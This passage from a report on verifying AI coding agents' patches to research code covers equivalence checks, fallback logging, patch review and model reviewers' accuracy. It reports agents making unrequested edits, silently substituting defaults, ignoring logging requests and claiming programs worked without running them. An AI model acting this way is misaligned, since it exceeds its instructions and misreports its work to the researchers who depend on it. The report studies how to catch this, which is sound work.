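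Those 88 runs had passed thousands of checks each, on average, and most still behaved differently somewhere. A matching score in the three-run check is only one comparison, so it is fairly weak evidence that the agent preserved everything. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, a difference on one input disproves equivalence, but finding no difference covers only the inputs tested.

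The failure rates don't carry over to research code, because an extension usually changes far fewer lines than a migration, but the method could. A second agent could receive the original repository and the patched one with the option off, and look for an input that gives different outputs. Comparing the processed data, the first training loss and the individual predictions would also give the researcher many more chances to notice a change than comparing only the final accuracy.

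*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a simpler combination for its refactoring tasks. It runs the project's tests before and after the agent's change, and a model grades whether the patch makes the requested changes and avoids harmful ones. This approach still depends on good tests, which research repositories often lack.

### Logging fallbacks and reading the patch

A log can show the partial fallback that the three scores would probably miss. In the earlier sketch of the parse-tree error, the exception handler returned the sentence unchanged. One more line of code in the handler would count how often that happens.

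```python
    except ValueError:
        counts["unaltered"] += 1    # print the total when the run ends
        return tree
```

If the run ends with the message "400 of 1,000 sentences unaltered", the researcher doesn't have to infer the problem from the accuracy. Default values need a counter too, because no exception occurred in the radon case when the value was set to 0.0.

A log counts only the fallbacks that someone recognised as fallbacks when writing the code. It also depends on the agent adding the counter, and Ouatiti and colleagues found that agents often ignored requests about logging. It may be safer to tell the agent to stop with an error whenever it can't make the requested change, since a crash is hard to overlook. Neither measure detects code that runs on every input but computes the wrong thing.

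A reviewer can check a patch for over-editing by matching each changed block to the part of the instruction that requires it. Any block without a match may be over-editing. Finding such edits takes little knowledge of the repository, but judging whether they matter takes much more. In the Re-reading task, any careful reader could see that nobody had asked for the metadata edit, but only someone who knew or searched the code would realise that it affected the experiment.

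To avoid guessing which edits are safe, a reviewer who doesn't know the code could follow a stricter rule and undo every unrequested edit before running the experiment again. If the result changes or the program crashes, at least one of those edits mattered, and someone has to find out why.

The rule doesn't help when every edit in the patch is correct and requested but something is missing, as in the early-stopping example.

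### How well reviewers catch wrong patches

Many agent patches get little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular software repositories. About 39% had a recorded review. Of those, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People therefore left a review on about 16% of all the pull requests, although maintainers may also read code without commenting. More than a quarter of the human comments steered an agent instead of assessing the code or managing the review.

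When people do review such code, they seem to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, perhaps because they found more faults or because the code was harder to follow. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers judge these changes. None of this work measures how often a person catches a silent deviation, and all of it concerns ordinary software.

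The evidence on model reviewers is better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stronger set of tests, and 35 as correct. The reviewer saw the problem description and the full repository, and could run code and write its own tests. The table shows five of the nine combinations of model and effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering.

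| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | $0.01 |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. It rejected few correct ones, so a rejection deserves attention, but an acceptance is only modest evidence that a patch is correct. Shen and colleagues calculate that if half of the incoming patches are wrong, 67.5% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort are correct. About half of the finished *RExBench* runs from the strongest agents were wrong, so a reviewer that did equally well on research code would raise the share of sound results from about half to two thirds among those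 it accepted.

The reviewers' true error rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting some of them could have been right. Shen and Zhang also work for a company that makes a tool for reviewing patches this way, though these results do little to promote it.

Familiarity with the project may also have affected the reviews. Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the changed lines in the official fixes without seeing the repository, not counting lines that appeared in the problem description. It had presumably seen the fixes in training. When memory of a fix was decisive in its review, Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%), compared with 54 of 117 (46%) otherwise. Harder problems could explain part of this difference. A new research extension has no published fix to remember, so the reviewer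 would have to rely on the instruction and the code.

### An agent as its own checker

The three-run check can't be used when an agent has to fill in a missing function, because the program it receives can't run. In AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues also removed the numerical results from the papers, so the agent had no published score to compare with. They instead tested whether a model could recognise its own correct attempts.

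GPT-4o restored a single missing function correctly in 30 of 85 tasks (35.3%) with one attempt, and in 41 (48.2%) when Kim and colleagues gave it five attempts and counted the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 31.8% to 42.2%. Picking the best attempt required the true results, which a researcher wouldn't have. When the model chose among its own five attempts, it achieved only part of this improvement.

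The model had to choose the best of five versions of the function from only the function's name, its description and the code of each version. The prompt did not include the paper, the rest of the repository or the results of running each version. A checker that could run the five versions could at least discard the ones that crash.

The model also had to choose a best attempt, even when all of them were wrong. This was the case for GPT-4o's five attempts on 44 of the 85 tasks. A researcher would find it more useful to learn that none of the versions worked than to get a ranking of them.

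Edwards and colleagues recommend stricter verification, ideally built into the agent so that it doesn't depend on the user. They also suggest a more targeted defence against over-editing and a scratchpad where agents can run small pieces of code to catch errors such as wrong file paths. They would like benchmarks to check more intermediate steps, which would make silent deviations easier to trace, but they warn that these checks take a lot of manual work and don't suit every task.

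They don't specify a verification procedure. The agent framework could carry out the three runs automatically and attach the scores, the fallback counts and the list of changed files to the patch. The framework is a better choice for this than the agent, since the agents in *ResearchEnvBench* sometimes claimed that programs worked without having run them. Someone who knows what the new method should compute would still have to supply the hand-worked example for it.
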